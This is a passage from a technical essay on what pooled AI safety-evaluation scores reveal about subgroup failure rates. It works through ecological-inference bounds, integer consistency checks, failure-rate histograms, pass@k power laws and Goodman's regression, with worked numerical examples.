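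Within these intervals, the subgroups' failure rates also constrain one another. If the subgroup of 20 tasks accounts for all 20 failures, every other subgroup has none. Cross and Manski (2000), in *Regressions, Short and Long*, studied the general problem of combining one dataset that links outcomes to places with another that links places to groups. As Tam Cho and Manski summarise their results, the possible combinations of group averages form a convex set with finitely many corners. For tasks that either pass or fail, you can find a corner by assigning failures to one subgroup until every task in it has failed, then to the next, until no failures are left. If 2,000 tasks divide into three subgroups of 20, 200 and 1,780, and 20 fail, the set is a triangle, with all 20 failures in a single subgroup at each corner.

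### Several pooled scores

More scores can narrow the ranges or eliminate them. The published failure rates y satisfy y = Ap, where A is the design matrix of mixture weights and p is the vector of subgroup failure rates. These equations determine subgroup k's failure rate if adding multiples of the published scores, some possibly negative, can cancel every other subgroup's rate and leave only subgroup k's. This requires the *unit vector* for subgroup k, which has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, to lie in the *row space* of A, the set of all weighted sums of its rows.

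In the two-suite example, no combination of the two totals gives the number of failures in group 1, but a third total for all 300 tasks would be enough to find it. Adding the two suite totals counts the failures in group 1 twice and those in the other groups once, so subtracting the overall total leaves the number of failures in group 1.

If the unit vector is not in the row space, there is some pattern of changes to the subgroup rates that alters p_k but none of the published scores. As long as all the rates are strictly between 0 and 1, a small change of this kind gives another possible explanation of the same report. One can find how far p_k can move by *linear programming*, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here it finds the minimum and maximum of p_k subject to

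Ap = y and 0 ≤ p_j ≤ 1 for every subgroup j.

Rounding is easy to include, by replacing each equation with a pair of inequalities.

Consider a developer who reports failures by language and by type of request, but not for each combination of the two. Suppose that the 2,000 tasks divide as follows, and write x for the unknown number of failures on Portuguese requests about weapons:

| | Weapons | Other requests | Published total |
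|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | x of 40 | 8 − x of 360 | 8 of 400 |
| English | 9 − x of 160 | 3 + x of 1,440 | 12 of 1,600 |
| Published total | 9 of 200 | 11 of 1,800 | 20 of 2,000 |

No count can be negative, so x is between 0 and 8, and the failure rate for Portuguese weapons requests is between 0% and 20%. The upper limit would have been 50% using only the overall total. We also know from the breakdowns that at least three of the failures were on English requests unrelated to weapons, which we could not have learned from the overall total. We can read the limits directly from this table, but we need the linear program when there are dozens of subgroups and overlapping scores.

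Separate scores for different sets of tasks can also narrow the possible range. Suppose suite A has 900 English tasks and 100 Portuguese ones, with 20 failures, and suite B has 100 English tasks and 900 different Portuguese ones, with 400 failures. If the developer published only the combined total of 420 failures in 2,000 tasks, each language could have a failure rate anywhere from 0% to 42%. With separate totals, one can calculate the limits on each language's failures in each suite and add them up, as *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) does for voting precincts. English tasks can account for at most 100 of the failures in suite B, so at least 300 were in Portuguese, and the Portuguese failure rate is at least 30%. English tasks can have at most 20 failures in suite A and 100 in suite B, so the English failure rate is at most 12%.

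This works because each suite consists mostly of one language. Adding more suites doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. Tam Cho and Manski point out that each new precinct adds one equation but two unknowns, because each group may vote differently there. To solve the system, researchers typically assume that each group votes the same way everywhere and fit a regression across precincts with different mixes of groups.

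### Exceptions at the edges

Sometimes the published figures determine a subgroup's result even though its unit vector is not in the row space. The simplest case is a pooled failure rate of zero, where no subgroup had any failures. If the pooled rate is 100%, every subgroup's rate is also 100%. The width formula shows that these are the only exceptions for a single pooled score, unless the subgroup makes up the entire set.

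We can learn much more from a zero when there are several scores. If the Portuguese total in the table were zero, both Portuguese entries would have to be zero, and each English entry would equal the total for its type of request.

Even in these cases, the reader learns only what happened in the run that produced the published figures. A subgroup with no failures in that run may still have an underlying failure rate above zero. In general, the intervals hold exactly for the observed share of failures but must be somewhat wider to cover the underlying rate, especially in small subgroups.

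### When whole numbers reveal more

In small categories, the fact that failures are whole numbers can reveal far more than the intervals would suggest. Suppose that a developer tests 7 tasks in one category, 11 in another and 13 in a third, and publishes the average of the three failure rates, giving each category equal weight. With a, b and c failures, the average is

(a/7 + b/11 + c/13) / 3 = (143a + 91b + 77c) / 3003.

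The numerator on the right is a whole number, so possible averages differ by at least 1/3003, or about 0.033 percentage points. A percentage printed to two decimals is therefore enough to identify the numerator.

The numerator then determines the three counts. Both 91 and 77 are multiples of 7, so the remainder after dividing the numerator by 7 depends only on a, and each value of a from 0 to 6 gives a different remainder. Dividing by 11 and 13 gives b and c in the same way. For example, an average of 12.09% requires a numerator of 363, and the only solution is two failures in the first category, none in the second and one in the third. Without the whole-number restriction, the Duncan–Davis interval would allow any of the three categories a failure rate of up to 36%.

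The method's one limitation is that it can't distinguish a category where the model failed every task from one where it failed none, because both give the same remainder. An average of 33.33%, for example, means that the model failed every task in one category and none in the other two, but the failed category could be any of the three.

An average rounded to one decimal place does not always determine the failure counts. Four failures in the second category and none elsewhere give an average of 12.12%, while another set of counts, with no failures in the second category, gives 12.09%. Both round to 12.1%, so a reader who saw only the rounded average couldn't tell whether the second category had four failures or none. Some rounded averages have only one solution. For example, 18.5% is possible only with one, two and three failures in the first, second and third categories, respectively.

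The result also depends on the category sizes. If each category had 10 tasks, every failure would raise the average by the same amount, so only the total number of failures could be recovered from it. If the categories had 97, 101 and 103 tasks, there would be more than a million combinations of failure counts but only 10,001 possible percentages with two decimals, so each printed figure would fit more than 100 combinations on average.

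Researchers already use the same property of whole numbers to detect errors in published work. The *GRIM test* (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported mean is possible given the sample size. A pass rate of 98.3% on 40 equally weighted tasks would fail the test, because 39 passes would give 97.5% and 40 would give 100%. *Statistical heartburn* (2017) applied this kind of check to four articles about pizza from a food research laboratory. It explains that means of whole-number data, reported to two decimals, can be impossible when the sample is smaller than 100.

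Fazekas and Kovács (2023) developed a similar test for machine learning in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. Their software searches for whole-number counts of correct answers that would produce all the reported scores after rounding. If there are none, a score or the assumed description of the experiment must be wrong. They had earlier used this approach to analyze more than 100 papers on segmenting blood vessels in retinal images, and concluded that most of the papers ranked methods by figures that were not directly comparable.

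For averages across several datasets, trying every combination soon takes too long, so *mlscorecheck* (2023), the paper describing the software, uses integer linear programming. The tests only check whether a solution exists, but the same equations could give the minimum and maximum number of failures in each category, which a reader of a safety report would want.

### Bounds on exam pass rates

An application to school exams shows how wide the ranges can be. Moon (2025), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, used results from Rhode Island's spring 2019 mathematics and English exams for grades 3 to 8. The data included the pass rate in each of four counties. They also included the shares of students who were white, economically disadvantaged or still learning English, but not how many students had each combination of these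 characteristics.

Moon wanted to bound the difference in pass rates between white and non-white students who were alike in the other two respects. For any assumed counts of students in each combination, a linear program gives the range of possible differences. Moon's method searches over all counts consistent with the published shares and takes the lowest and highest differences it finds.

The ranges were so wide that the results were almost useless. Among students who were neither disadvantaged nor learning English, the mathematics pass rate for white students could be anywhere from 97.4 percentage points below to 89.7 points above the rate for non-white students. For the other three comparisons in mathematics, the range was the full −100 to +100 points.

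Moon then assumed that, within each county, disadvantaged students passed no more often than otherwise similar students. This narrowed the first range only slightly, to between −90.9 and +89.7 points. For the English exam, Moon also assumed that students still learning the language passed no more often than otherwise similar students. The narrowest range there was still −100 to +74.9 points, and every range included zero.

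A much stronger assumption is that students with the same three characteristics had the same pass rate in every county. No set of pass rates fit both this assumption and the county figures, so the data rejected it. Pooled results can disprove an assumption even when they provide little information about the groups.

Pooled data from several counties or test suites can sometimes determine which of two groups has the higher average without further restrictions. In the example with suites A and B, the totals alone prove that the Portuguese failure rate is at least 18 percentage points higher than the English one. Moon claims that pooled data can never do this, because all groups might perform at the pooled rate, but that argument holds in general only for a single county or a single pooled score.

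Two features of the exam study also made its ranges wider than they might be for an AI evaluation. Moon merged school districts into counties to keep the computation manageable, which discarded information about how results varied within a county. The number of students in each combination was unknown, whereas a benchmark's designers can count the tasks in each combination and publish the counts. A small subgroup can have a high failure rate despite a good pooled score only because its weight is small, not because of either feature.

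### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

The usual objection is that the intervals are correct but uninformative. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) note in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that they are often wide and may reveal little about the quantity of interest. Moon concludes that researchers with only aggregate data may have to make strong assumptions. If the bounds on a category's failure rate are 0% and 100%, a safety team can't use them to decide which category to fix.

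Tam Cho and Manski reply that even wide bounds show how much of a conclusion comes from the data. They illustrate this with hypothetical election results from two precincts. If each racial group votes the same way in both precincts, 19% of Black voters chose the Democrat. If people in the same precinct vote alike regardless of race, the figure is about 54%. Both estimates are consistent with the totals, which allow anything from 0% to 100%. Someone who saw only one of them might not realise that the assumption had determined the answer. Researchers who disagree about the assumptions can all accept the bounds.

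Wide bounds can also be enough for a decision. Tam Cho and Manski describe a calculation of how the 1996 US presidential election would have turned out with a different population, if people of each age group and ethnicity in each state had voted the same way. With the population forecast for 2004, the Democratic candidate would have won between 302 and 477 electoral votes, and even the low end is above the 270 needed to win. With the population forecast for 2020, the range was 51 to 538, which is too wide to determine the winner.

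A company deploying an AI model could do a similar calculation. Suppose again that the model failed 20 of 2,000 tasks, and that 200 of the tasks were in Portuguese. The Portuguese failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. If 30% of the company's own requests will be in Portuguese, the overall failure rate will be highest if all 20 failures were in Portuguese, and lowest if none were:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0% = 3%
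0.3 × 0% + 0.7 × 1.11% = 0.78%.

If the company can tolerate a rate of 5%, it doesn't need to know the Portuguese rate. But the calculation assumes that the company's requests resemble the test tasks in each language and that the subgroup rates hold beyond the test run.

When the bounds are too wide to answer the question, Tam Cho and Manski recommend adding assumptions one at a time, starting with the most plausible, to show what each one contributes. In the example above, one might first assume that the model fails at least as often in Portuguese as in the other languages. The Portuguese rate must then be at least the pooled rate, so its range shrinks from 0–10% to 1–10%.

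Assumptions about direction can sometimes narrow the ranges much more. Elzayn and colleagues used county data to compare Covid-19 vaccination rates among Democrats and Republicans in the United States. They assumed that differences between the parties within a county ran in the same direction as differences between more and less Republican counties among people of the same party. Health records for about a million people supported this assumption. Under it, the vaccination rate was between 61% and 81% for Democrats and between 33% and 56% for Republicans. The range for the difference was about 67% narrower than without the assumption, and no longer included zero.

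Jiang and colleagues tested a stronger assumption, that each group's average rate changes linearly with the group's share of the local population, on 459 datasets with known true answers. They set aside datasets that showed signs of violating the assumption or had very wide bounds initially, which left 181. In these, the method narrowed the Duncan–Davis interval by about 45% on average, and the new interval excluded the true value in only four cases. The published version of *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* expanded the collection to 8,430 datasets.

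But the success rate applies only to the 39% of datasets that passed the screening, and the method needs many local units with different mixtures. The smallest of the 459 datasets had 145 units, whereas a safety report that publishes four suite totals has only four units.

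## The case that the spread of failure rates can be recovered without naming tasks

Tomography and bounds are both used to estimate labelled failure rates, meaning a rate for each named task. For some decisions, such as planning repairs, a developer may need only the unlabelled distribution, which is the histogram of failure rates across tasks. It shows whether a few tasks fail nearly every time or all of them fail occasionally.

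The histogram of failure rates is easier to recover than each task's labelled rate because many different explanations of the same results have the same histogram. If 25 tasks out of 400 each fail on 80% of runs and the others never fail, there are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose the 25. All of these choices give the same histogram, so recovering it doesn't require working out which 25 tasks fail, as recovering the labelled rates would.

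### Factorising the failure count

Suppose that a developer runs n tasks many times and publishes only X, the total number of failures in each replicate. The tasks fail independently, and task i fails with probability pᵢ. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, review the mathematics of such totals. A central tool is the polynomial used earlier to find the failure rates in a suite, called the generating function:

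E[z^X] = Π (1 − pᵢ + pᵢz).

The polynomial's coefficients are the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and more failures, which a reader can estimate from the replicates. The factor for task i equals zero at z = −(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, so each root z gives one failure rate, 1/(1 − z).

Suppose, for example, that there are two tasks, and that neither fails in 45% of replicates, exactly one fails in 50% and both fail in 5%. The polynomial is 0.45 + 0.5z + 0.05z², and its roots are −1 and −9. One task therefore fails on half its runs and the other on a tenth.

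Tasks that always fail cause no difficulty in principle, although tomography could not handle them. Each one contributes a factor of z, so the number of such tasks equals the smallest total that can occur. Tasks that never fail contribute a factor of 1 and lower the degree of the polynomial.

Recovering the failure rates doesn't contradict Székely and Rao's result that the distribution of one sum generally can't separate even two hidden quantities. That result applies to quantities that could have almost any distribution, whereas a task can only pass or fail, so its distribution has just one unknown number, its failure rate pᵢ. With n tasks there are n unknowns, and the probabilities of 0 to n failures give n independent equations. But these probabilities don't depend on the order of the tasks, so the reader learns the list of rates without learning which task or subgroup each rate belongs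 to.

The difficulty is the amount of data. The following table gives the distribution of the total for two different sets of four tasks.

| Failures in a replicate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 0%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 25% | 57.422% | 35.547% | 6.641% | 0.391% | 0% |
| Rates of 3.7%, 3.7%, 21.3% and 21.3% | 57.428% | 35.522% | 6.677% | 0.366% | 0.006% |

The clearest difference is that all four tasks in the second set fail together about once in 16,000 replicates, so a reader would need tens of thousands of replicates to tell the two sets apart.

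Both sets come from a construction by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2015) in *Properly Learning Poisson Binomial Distributions in Almost Polynomial Time*. With ten tasks, it produces two lists of rates that differ by up to almost four percentage points, but the probability of any event differs by at most about two in a billion. They use the construction to prove that estimating every rate to within ε can require 2^(c/ε) replicates, for some constant c, so halving the permitted error squares that number.

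Learning the distribution of the total takes far fewer replicates than recovering the individual rates. Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2011), in *Learning Poisson Binomial Distributions*, show that roughly 1/ε² replicates are enough to learn it to within ε, however many tasks there are. The two results are compatible because most of the detail in a list of rates has almost no effect on the total. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the distribution of any such total is within ε of one produced by tasks with only about log(1/ε) different rates.

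Suppose the developer also publishes how many tasks failed on both of two attempts, on all of three, and so on. A task fails on all of k attempts with probability pᵢᵏ, so the expected k-th total is the sum of the k-th powers of the rates. The Newton–Girard formulas convert these sums into the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the rates. This recovers every rate if the sums are exact, but a small error in a coefficient can cause large errors in the roots. Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Powers of Poisson Binomial Distributions*, prove that the exponential requirement remains even with all these extra totals.

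### The spread from two numbers

A reader who gives up the full list of rates can still learn how unequal they are, from the average pooled failure rate and how much it varies between runs. The previous formula for the variance of a total was

Var(X) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)².

Let V be the variance of the failure rates across tasks, which is the last sum divided by n. Let SD be the standard deviation of the pooled failure rate, X/n, from one run to the next, so that Var(X) = n²·SD². Dividing the formula by n and rearranging gives

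V = p̄(1 − p̄) − n·SD².

V is zero when every task has the same failure rate, which is also when the pooled rate varies most. V reaches its maximum, p̄(1 − p̄), when every task either always fails or never does, so the pooled rate never changes.

Suppose that a set of 400 tasks has an average failure rate of 5% and an SD of 0.5 percentage points. Then

V = 0.05 × 0.95 − 400 × 0.005² = 0.0475 − 0.0100 = 0.0375.

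This variance is 79% of the maximum, so a few tasks must cause most of the failures. The average of the squared failure rates is V + p̄² = 0.04, and dividing by p̄ gives 0.8. This means that if you picked a failure at random and reran its task, the probability of another failure would be 80%, compared with 5% if all tasks had equal failure rates. At least 60% of the failures come from tasks that fail at least half the time, and at most 40 tasks can fail that often.

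These two numbers don't determine the rest of the histogram. Here are two histograms that fit both of them:

| | Histogram A | Histogram B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | 25 tasks fail on 80% of runs, 375 never fail | 16 tasks always fail, 384 fail on 1.04% of runs |
| Pooled failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| SD between runs | 0.50 points | 0.50 points |
| Tasks that fail on most of three attempts, on average | 22 | 16 |
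| Tasks that fail at least once in 100 attempts, on average | 25 | 265 |

The fourth row shows that some quantities hardly depend on the choice of histogram. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) derives the exact range for the result of a majority vote, given the mean and variance of the success rates. The same formulas apply to failures, and A and B lie at or very near the two ends of the range. The last row shows a quantity that the mean and variance barely constrain. Under A, repairing 25 prompts would make the model safe on this test, but under B every prompt carries some risk.

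The SD has to come from repeated runs of the same tasks, because the standard error formula √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n) would always give V = 0. An SD estimated from m runs has a relative error of about 1/√(2(m − 1)), or 35% for five runs. If all 400 tasks had the same failure rate, the true SD would be 1.09 points, but five runs would still give an estimate of 0.5 or less about 7% of the time. With 20 runs, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. An estimate that low from five runs therefore suggests that the failures are concentrated but doesn't establish it.

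The formula also assumes that tasks fail independently. If tasks tend to fail together in the same run, the SD rises and the calculated V is too low, which makes the failures look less concentrated than they are.

### Counting how often each task failed

Five replicates of an evaluation are also five attempts at every task. From the same runs, the developer could publish how many tasks failed 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, call such a list a *fingerprint*. They note that nothing else in the data helps to estimate the histogram, because the identity of the tasks doesn't matter. For 400 tasks, the expected fingerprints, rounded to whole tasks, are:

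| Number of failures in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram A | 375 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Histogram B | 364 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| All tasks fail on 5% of runs | 310 | 81 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three rows are easy to tell apart, but a reader with only the totals would need on the order of a hundred replicates to separate A from B. For example, a total below 16 would rule out B, but under A such a total occurs only about once in 60 replicates.

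Liu shows that, with two attempts per task, the share of tasks answered correctly both times gives the average squared success rate. Likewise, the share that fail both times gives the average squared failure rate, and subtracting p̄² from it gives V. Under A or B, about 16 tasks would fail both times and 8 would fail once. If all tasks had a 5% failure rate, about one would fail both times and 38 would fail once. Two runs that report these counts give stronger evidence of concentration than five pooled failure rates.

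Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, give an algorithm for any number of attempts, t. It first estimates the moments of the histogram. The k-th moment is the average of pᵏ across tasks, and pᵏ is the probability that a task fails on all of k attempts. If a task failed X times out of t, the algorithm takes every possible group of k attempts and calculates the share of groups in which all k failed,

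C(X, k) / C(t, k).

On average this share equals pᵏ, so its mean over all tasks estimates the k-th moment. The algorithm computes this estimate for every k from 1 to t. It then sets up a fine grid of possible failure rates from 0 to 1 and uses linear programming to choose the fraction of tasks at each point, so that the resulting moments match the estimates as closely as possible.

The error can be measured by sorting the true rates and the estimated rates and averaging the differences between them. With t attempts per task, the algorithm's error is at most π/t plus a term that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The obvious alternative, a histogram of each task's observed share of failures, has an error that falls only as 1/√t. Tian and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an expected error of 1/(4t) or less for every histogram, even with unlimited tasks. This is because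 the results of t attempts depend only on the histogram's first t moments, and some pairs of histograms share these moments but differ by at least 1/(2t).

These guarantees hold for any histogram, which makes them weak for the low failure rates typical of safety tests. If rates average 5%, guessing that no task ever fails gives an average error of only five percentage points. The guarantee of π/t improves on this guess only from 63 attempts per task. The other term grows roughly as 3ᵗ divided by the square root of the number of tasks, so keeping it small at 63 attempts would take more than 10⁶⁰ tasks. In practice the method can do much better than its guarantee, and Tian and colleagues report good results on data from politics, sports and the sex ratio of offspring.

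Vinayak and colleagues instead studied maximum likelihood, which chooses the histogram that makes the observed fingerprint most probable. Its error is also proportional to 1/t when t is at most on the order of log N, where N is the number of tasks. With more attempts, matching all the moments fails because the data are too noisy to estimate the high ones. Maximum likelihood keeps improving, with an error proportional to 1/√(t log N), and no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

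Their proof for larger numbers of attempts covers t up to about N^(2/9), which is only 7 for the 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts in Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment. They believe the result holds up to about N^(2/3), or 319. The same problem came up in the 1960s, when the psychologist F. M. Lord wanted to estimate how ability varied in a population from only a few test answers per person.

### Pooled scores for several attempts

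A shorter summary of repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. In capability tests, success means solving the problem. In tests of resistance to misuse, researchers often count a harmful response as a success for the attacker, so the equivalent figure is the share of tasks on which the model fails at least once:

F(k) = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ],

where E averages over tasks. The share of tasks on which the model fails every time is E[pᵏ], the k-th moment. Multiplying out (1 − p)ᵏ shows that F(k) depends only on the first k moments. For two attempts, F(2) is twice the first moment minus the second. If 5% of single attempts fail and 6% of tasks fail at least once in two attempts, the second moment is 0.04 and V is 0.0375, as before. However, F(k) is not proportional to p when k is above 1, so a reader can't enter it in the same linear equations as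 ordinary pooled failure rates.

One such figure can narrow the possible histograms considerably. In the AIR-Bench experiment, 27.3% of prompts produced at least one unsafe response in 150 attempts. A prompt with a failure rate of 2% or more would do so at least 95% of the time. Ignoring sampling error, at most 28.7% of prompts can therefore have a failure rate that high, so at least 71% fail less than 2% of the time, even though the pooled failure rate was 7.5%.

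In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the whole pass@k curve to study tasks with very low success rates. Earlier experiments had found that −log(pass@k) often falls as a *power law*, in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. Once most tasks have had a success, this quantity is almost equal to the share of tasks that have not. The power law is puzzling because a single task with success rate p has a (1 − p)ᵏ chance of no success in k attempts, and this chance falls exponentially. At a success rate of 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Under a power law with b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the share of tasks without a success.

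The explanation is that tasks with different success rates drop out at different times. After k attempts, most of the tasks that remain have success rates below about 1/k. Suppose that, near zero, the density of tasks with success rate p is Cp^(b−1), for some constant C. For large k, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), and the share of tasks without a success is about

∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

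where Γ is the gamma function, which is constant here because b is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the pooled curve follows a power law as k grows without limit, the density near zero must have this form.

They examined data from the Pythia family of language models on 128 mathematics problems, and from versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B on 159 harmful requests, each of which researchers had tried repeatedly to get the models to answer harmfully. For individual problems and requests, the curves fell exponentially, as expected. The distributions of success rates had tails resembling power laws, except for Llama 3 8B, which produced a harmful response to every request within the permitted number of attempts. It therefore had no tail of very resistant requests, and its pooled curve fell faster than a power law. *Don't Let Gains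 FADE* (2026) gives a theorem for this kind of case. If the density of tasks falls quickly enough as p approaches zero, the share of tasks without a success falls faster than every power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proposed a better way to estimate b. The standard method fits a straight line to the pooled curve on logarithmic axes. Theirs fits a distribution to the number of successes on each task and calculates the curve from that distribution. It treats a task with no successes in 1,000 attempts as having a success rate below 0.1% rather than zero. On synthetic data where they knew the true b, their method had about a tenth of the standard method's relative error. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation to reach the same accuracy.

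That method requires results for each task, but Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, estimate b from pooled counts alone. They attempt every problem once, remove the solved ones, and repeat. If R problems remain after n rounds, a power-law tail implies that about bR/n of them will be solved in the next round, once n is large. Plotting R divided by the number solved next against n therefore gives a line with slope 1/b. For Llama 3.1 8B on 164 programming problems, the first 15 rounds gave b = 0.34, the same value as the pass@k curve gave at large k. They did not report estimates for two larger models, which solved almost everything in the first few rounds.

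### Predicting beyond the attempts made

Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem concerns the curve as k grows without limit, but any real evaluation makes a finite number of attempts per task. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task identify only the first n moments of the histogram, however many tasks there are. Pass@k is identifiable for k up to n. Beyond that it is generally only partially identified, and the exponent b is not identifiable. They construct two histograms that give exactly the same distribution of results over 64 attempts, even though the share of unsolved tasks eventually falls exponentially under one and as 1/(k + 1) under the other.

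To see how much this matters in practice, they used public data in which Llama 3 models had attempted each problem 10,000 times. They calculated how precisely one could infer the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts from only 16 attempts per problem, given an unlimited number of similar problems. For the 70B model on 128 mathematics problems, the share could be between 0.003% and 7.6%, while the true value in the data was 3.1%. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%.

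The width of the range depends heavily on the histogram. On 127 grade-school arithmetic problems, the same model solved one problem on 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. The 64-attempt range was practically a single point because that one problem was so much harder than the others.

One published number is also enough to calculate a rough range. Singh and Singh show that if a share s of tasks had no success in n attempts, the share with no success in a larger number of attempts, k, is between s^(k/n) and s. In the five-attempt AIR-Bench run, 86.5% of prompts produced no unsafe response, so the formula gives a range of 1.3% to 86.5% for 150 attempts. The separate run with 150 attempts found 72.7%.

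A reader who wants a single forecast has to assume a shape for the histogram. A common choice is the *beta distribution*, a flexible family with two parameters, α and β. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), its variance is p̄(1 − p̄)/(α + β + 1), so the mean and V determine both parameters. In the 400-task example, the beta distribution gives about 44 tasks that fail at least once in 100 attempts. Histograms A and B, which have the same mean and V, gave 25 and 265.

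Singh and Singh compared forecasts from fitted beta distributions with estimates based on all 10,000 attempts. In three of their four cases, the forecast share of unsolved problems was 5% to 29% above the top of the estimated range. On the arithmetic problems, the bottom of the range was more than 85 times the forecast, because a smooth curve fitted to the easy problems missed the single hard one. The equivalent error in a safety test would be missing a rare failure.

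### When a user needs one subgroup

Suppose a hospital wants to know the failure rate on the Portuguese tasks, which are 40 of the 400. Even with a perfect histogram, it can conclude only that the rate is between the average of the 40 lowest rates and the average of the 40 highest. Under histogram A, that range is 0% to 50%, the same range that the pooled failure rate alone would give. Under histogram B, it is 1% to 41%.

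Tian and colleagues illustrate the same limitation with a hypothetical medical study of many genotypes, each shared by only a few people. The study could accurately estimate the distribution of disease risk across genotypes and still have too little data to tell which genotypes carry high risk.

The histogram becomes more useful if the hospital can run some tasks itself. Under either A or B, a randomly chosen task that fails once has an 80% chance of failing again, and one that passes has about a 1% chance of failing next time. One run of each task would therefore be a good guide to its failure rate. But these percentages apply to the Portuguese tasks only if they are a random selection from all 400, and the hospital is asking about Portuguese because it suspects they are not.

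## The case for using reports with different task mixtures

A hospital that needs the failure rate on Portuguese tasks can't read it off an unlabelled histogram, and a single pooled score gives only a range. A second suite with a different share of Portuguese tasks may be enough to calculate it. Suppose that suite A is 80% English and 20% Portuguese, that suite B is 20% English and 80% Portuguese, and that the same model fails 3% of the tasks in suite A and 9% in suite B. If e and p are the failure rates in English and Portuguese, then

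0.8e + 0.2p = 3%
0.2e + 0.8p = 9%.

Multiplying the first equation by four and subtracting the second leaves 3e = 3%, so the model fails 1% of English tasks and 11% of Portuguese ones.

Repeating suite A would not have given this answer, because only a new mixture adds an equation. Suite A alone is consistent with any Portuguese rate from 0% to 15%. With more subgroups, the reader needs at least as many suites as subgroups, and the suites' weights must differ enough that no equation can be derived from the others.

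Unlike network tomography, this method doesn't require the subgroups to fail independently. It can also handle tasks that always fail, because they count toward a subgroup's rate like any others.

The mixtures have to differ substantially. If each suite has 1,000 tasks that fail independently at their language's rate, the estimate of the English rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. With mixtures of 55/45 and 45/55 instead, the two pooled rates would be 5.5% and 6.5%, and the solution would be e = 5.5 × 5.5% − 4.5 × 6.5% = 1%. The factors of 5.5 and 4.5 also multiply the random errors in the pooled rates, so the standard error rises to about 5 points, roughly five times the English rate itself.

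### From Robinson's warning to Goodman's line

Social scientists have long used differences between places in this way, with areas in place of suites and groups of people in place of subgroups. They often checked informally whether areas with more members of a group also had more of some behaviour. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) showed that this check can be badly misleading.

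In the 1930 US census, 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was therefore positive, at 0.118. But across the nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate people was −0.619, so divisions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

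If each group's illiteracy rate had been the same in every division, the nine points would have lain on a rising straight line, and the correlation would have been exactly 1. The rates must therefore have differed between divisions. Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between individuals.

Leo Goodman proposed in 1953 that a regression could recover the group rates under suitable conditions. Zax (2018), in *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity*, sets out the reasoning. Let s be one group's share of an area's population. If that group's rate is p, the other group's rate is e and the pooled rate is y, then

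y = (1 − s)e + sp = e + (p − e)s.

If both rates are the same everywhere, data from two areas determine them exactly, as in the example with suites A and B. With more areas, Goodman's regression fits a straight line to the pooled rates plotted against s. The line's height at s = 0 estimates e, and its height at s = 1 estimates p. For the two suites, these heights are 1% and 11%.

As Zax points out, perfectly constant rates would put every area exactly on the line, and fits like that do not appear in the literature. Goodman's regression can still work when the rates vary between areas, provided the variation is unrelated to the mixture. For safety reports, this means a subgroup's failure rate must not tend to be higher or lower in suites where that subgroup makes up a larger share.

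### When the failure rates change with the mixture

A developer might well break this condition. Suite A could be a general safety test with a few translated prompts, while suite B could come from Portuguese-speaking specialists who spent months looking for prompts that make the model fail. Here are three explanations of the same pooled rates:

| | English, suite A | Portuguese, suite A | English, suite B | Portuguese, suite B |
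|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates in both suites | 1% | 11% | 1% | 11% |
| Harder Portuguese prompts in suite B | 3% | 3% | 3% | 10.5% |
| Harder prompts of both kinds in suite B | 3% | 3% | 9% | 9% |

All three rows give 3% for suite A and 9% for suite B. In the second row, the model handles ordinary prompts equally well in both languages, but the calculation would still put the Portuguese rate at 11 times the English one. In the third row, language makes no difference at all. Political scientists call this pattern the *neighbourhood model*, because in it everyone in an area behaves alike regardless of group.

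More suites would not necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose that many suites, with every possible Portuguese share s, all lie exactly on the line from 1% to 11%. The perfect fit looks like strong evidence for constant rates. But the same line results if the rates, in percentage points, are

English: 1 + ds
Portuguese: 11 − d(1 − s)

for some constant d. When we weight these rates by 1 − s and s and add them, the terms containing d cancel. If d is 0, the rates are constant. If d is 10, the two languages have the same failure rate in every suite, and both rates rise as the share of Portuguese increases.

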